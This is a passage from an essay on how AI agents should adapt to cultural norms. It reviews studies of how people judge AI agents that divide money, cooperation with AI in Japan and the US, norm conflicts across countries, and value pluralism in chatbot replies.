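These ideas give fairly definite answers in the two cases. Gabriel thinks that people who did not know their place in society would probably rule out actions that benefit nobody. A fine costs money to both the person who imposes it and the person who pays it. Fining a free rider can make up for this loss if he contributes more afterwards, but fining a contributor only gives her a reason to contribute less. A resident who did not know whether he would impose or pay such fines would have good reason to forbid them.

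A false expense claim benefits the employee, but it deceives the employer, who would never agree to a standard that allowed it. An accountant may not falsify a client's tax return just because other taxpayers cheat, and the same could hold for the agent.

Fair procedures have their own weaknesses. We can only guess what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Actual agreement can also be weaker than it appears. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including privacy and fairness, but substantial differences in how the guidelines interpreted those principles. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The most widely accepted rights are also mostly prohibitions, which don't determine how much of a bonus an agent should share with a stranger. An agent that respects these rights still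 needs evidence about what people want.

Milli and colleagues tried such a combination on a small scale. They ranked posts by users' answers, but many posts tied because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent. The researchers first broke these ties at random. When they instead favoured posts without hostility towards political opponents, hostile content fell greatly, and users did not see more posts from their own side than in the other feeds. The ranking still followed users' answers, and the researchers applied their own principle only to posts that users wanted equally.

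### What people expect of an AI agent

The games and surveys in earlier sections concern how people treat one another. When an AI agent divides money in a person's place, people may hold it to a different standard.

Niszczota and Antoniou used Krupka and Weber's method to ask 1,153 people in Britain how appropriate each way of dividing £10 with a stranger was. Half read about a person who makes the decision and half about a person who delegates it to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But participants rated every gift from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when the model made it, by 0.10 to 0.21 points on a scale from −1 to +1. The drop was largest for a gift of £4.

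People would therefore disapprove more of an agent that copied human gifts of less than half than of the humans it copied. Some of this disapproval may be a reaction to delegating the decision, because even the rating for an equal split fell by 0.20. The amount seems to matter too, since the drop was smaller for gifts above half and disappeared for the largest.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to refuse each offer in the ultimatum game. They judged refusals by a model much like refusals by a person, and thought it no more acceptable to refuse a low offer from a model than from a person. But they rated refusing an offer of more than half as 0.12 to 0.17 points more acceptable if a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a model should not be too generous with the money of the person it acts for. If so, the agent would have less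 freedom than its user to be either selfish or lavish. Both samples came from rich Western countries, so it remains unknown whether these expectations vary between cultures.

How people treat AI agents seems to vary between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study. The Japanese participants each played a single game for money against a person or an AI. Some played a trust game, in which the first player could end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Others played a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the percentage who cooperated.

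| Role | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | US, with a person | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player in the trust game | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Player in the prisoner's dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

The American second players knew that the AI had already trusted them, and most exploited the AI. Across the two games, Americans who exploited a cooperative AI reported little guilt, 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, while players in Japan who did so reported 2.5.

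These rates change what a sensible agent should do for its user. An agent that plays first against an American and hands over the decision can expect 0.34 × 70 ≈ 24 points, less than the 30 from ending the game. A person who does the same can expect 0.75 × 70 ≈ 53. In Japan the agent can expect 0.56 × 70 ≈ 39, so handing over the decision is the better choice. About three quarters of the Americans who played first against a person trusted the second player. An agent that copied them would usually lose its user money, because people would not treat it as they treat a person.

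Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan do not exploit AI, but their evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger than their evidence that Japanese players treat people and AI alike. The Japanese rate in the trust game was still ten points lower with an AI than with a person, and the groups were too small to rule out a real drop. The Japanese data date from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the American data are older. The players read about an AI that was being developed to care about outcomes as humans do, with no mention of a person behind it, and Americans might feel worse about taking money from an agent's owner.

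### Disagreement within a country

Even one kind of evidence may not give a single answer for a country. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied situations in which a personal preference conflicts with a local norm. For example, a guest at a meal in India may want to start while the food is hot, but custom requires waiting for the host. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate.

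Brazilians and Indians gave in to the preference more often in their own choices than in their judgements of what is appropriate, while Americans and South Africans did so less often. The gaps were modest. The country where a situation took place influenced the answers more than whether people were asked what they would choose or what is appropriate.

Participants agreed least about their own countries. Someone who lives in India may know some families who wait for the host and others who don't, while a foreigner may know only the rule. If this explains the result, engineers who take norms from foreign annotators or reference works will overestimate consensus. The study took its norms from existing datasets, one derived from Wikipedia, and used an AI model to generate the conflicting preferences. Participants also had only two options, so they could not choose to ask the host for permission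 to start.

Borah and colleagues tested AI models on similar conflicts. A Mistral model almost always followed the norm, while a Llama model often allowed the preference. An engineer's choice of model therefore partly determines how strictly a system enforces local custom. Models often picked the majority's answer without reflecting which situations divided people. The highest correlation between variation in a model's answers and variation in people's answers was only 0.24.

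A much larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They were shown ordinary requests to a chatbot and, for each one, chose among replies written to express different values. The researchers scored most of these choices on the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression. In every country, some people clearly leaned towards traditional replies and others towards secular ones, and people also divided on the second dimension. The English replies of 21 AI models were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41 per cent of people by the researchers' measure.

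The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, including about seven for each of the two dimensions. The replies scored 0, 0.5 or 1, so somebody who chose among them at random would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle. The models' scores vary less by chance because they are averages over more requests, so some of the apparent mismatch may be noise.

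Another of the team's results, which does not depend on these scores, matters for learning values from choices. Developers often draw several replies from a model and ask people to pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies in the usual way, the set contained a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average. If a grieving user would like a reply that mentions her faith but all four are secular, the developer records a preference for a secular reply whichever one she picks.

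Telling a model to write four replies that represent diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional reply to 60 per cent. The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. With such data, developers can fit a system to different groups or individuals within a country instead of giving everyone the majority's favourite reply.

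### Three tasks, different evidence

Much of the dispute over targets comes from treating cultural adaptation as one task. The table shows what evidence supporters of each position would use to predict a population, advise a user and act for someone among strangers.

| Position | Predicting a population | Advising a user | Acting among strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match what people endorse | Survey answers | The user's stated values | Principles that the user and the community endorse |
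| Match what people do at a cost | Behaviour under similar rules | The user's past choices | Typical local behaviour |
| Match judgements of concrete cases | Judgements of similar cases | The user's priorities in this case, and how others would judge the options | Judgements of what an AI agent may do in this role |
| Let no description decide alone | Whatever predicts best | All of this as information, within limits that prevent serious harm | An agreed standard for the role, with local evidence for what it leaves open |

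When the task is prediction, the positions hardly conflict, because predicting something does not mean approving of it. A researcher predicting how a country will answer a survey needs survey answers, and one predicting whether the neighbourhood fund will survive needs to know how residents behave when they can fine one another. Leaving out the fines on contributors because they are morally wrong would make the forecast less accurate. Moral objections apply to what people do with a prediction. A company might correctly predict that poor applicants will accept low pay, but offering it could still be wrong.

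An adviser can use several kinds of evidence without copying any of them. If the employee asks whether he should claim for a ride he never took, the adviser can tell him that many colleagues do, that most people condemn it and that he could lose his job. Correct information about other people can change what a user wants, as it did for the husbands in Riyadh. Gabriel uses the term "informed preference" for what a person would want if rational and well informed, and considers it a better guide than behaviour. But he points out that a well-informed person can still want to harm someone, so an adviser also needs limits.

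Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a user's preferences change over months and years, and that an assistant that tries to satisfy current preferences might manipulate them. They propose holding it to the standard of a good assistant instead. National averages are the weakest evidence for this task, because people within a country disagree so much and the adviser can ask the user directly.

An agent that acts among strangers affects people who did not choose it and may be unable to object, so its user's wishes cannot be the only standard. Local behaviour helps the agent predict how others will respond, as in the trust game, but an agent that copied this behaviour would fine generous neighbours. Asking people on both sides of such dealings what an AI agent should be allowed to do would give more direct evidence. People who want the agent to match judgements about concrete cases and people who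 insist on moral limits could usually agree to use this evidence. They would disagree only where most people approve of something harmful.

The couriers' agent in the opening example acts among strangers. Its designer could ask couriers in country A, who sometimes take a job and sometimes help with one, how an AI should divide the bonus of 100 when it acts for one of them. Suppose most say 50, although people there gave 20 in the experiment. The designer would have a reason to choose 50, but the experiment would suggest that the agent may be giving away 30 more on each job than its user would have, and that some couriers may want to switch it off.
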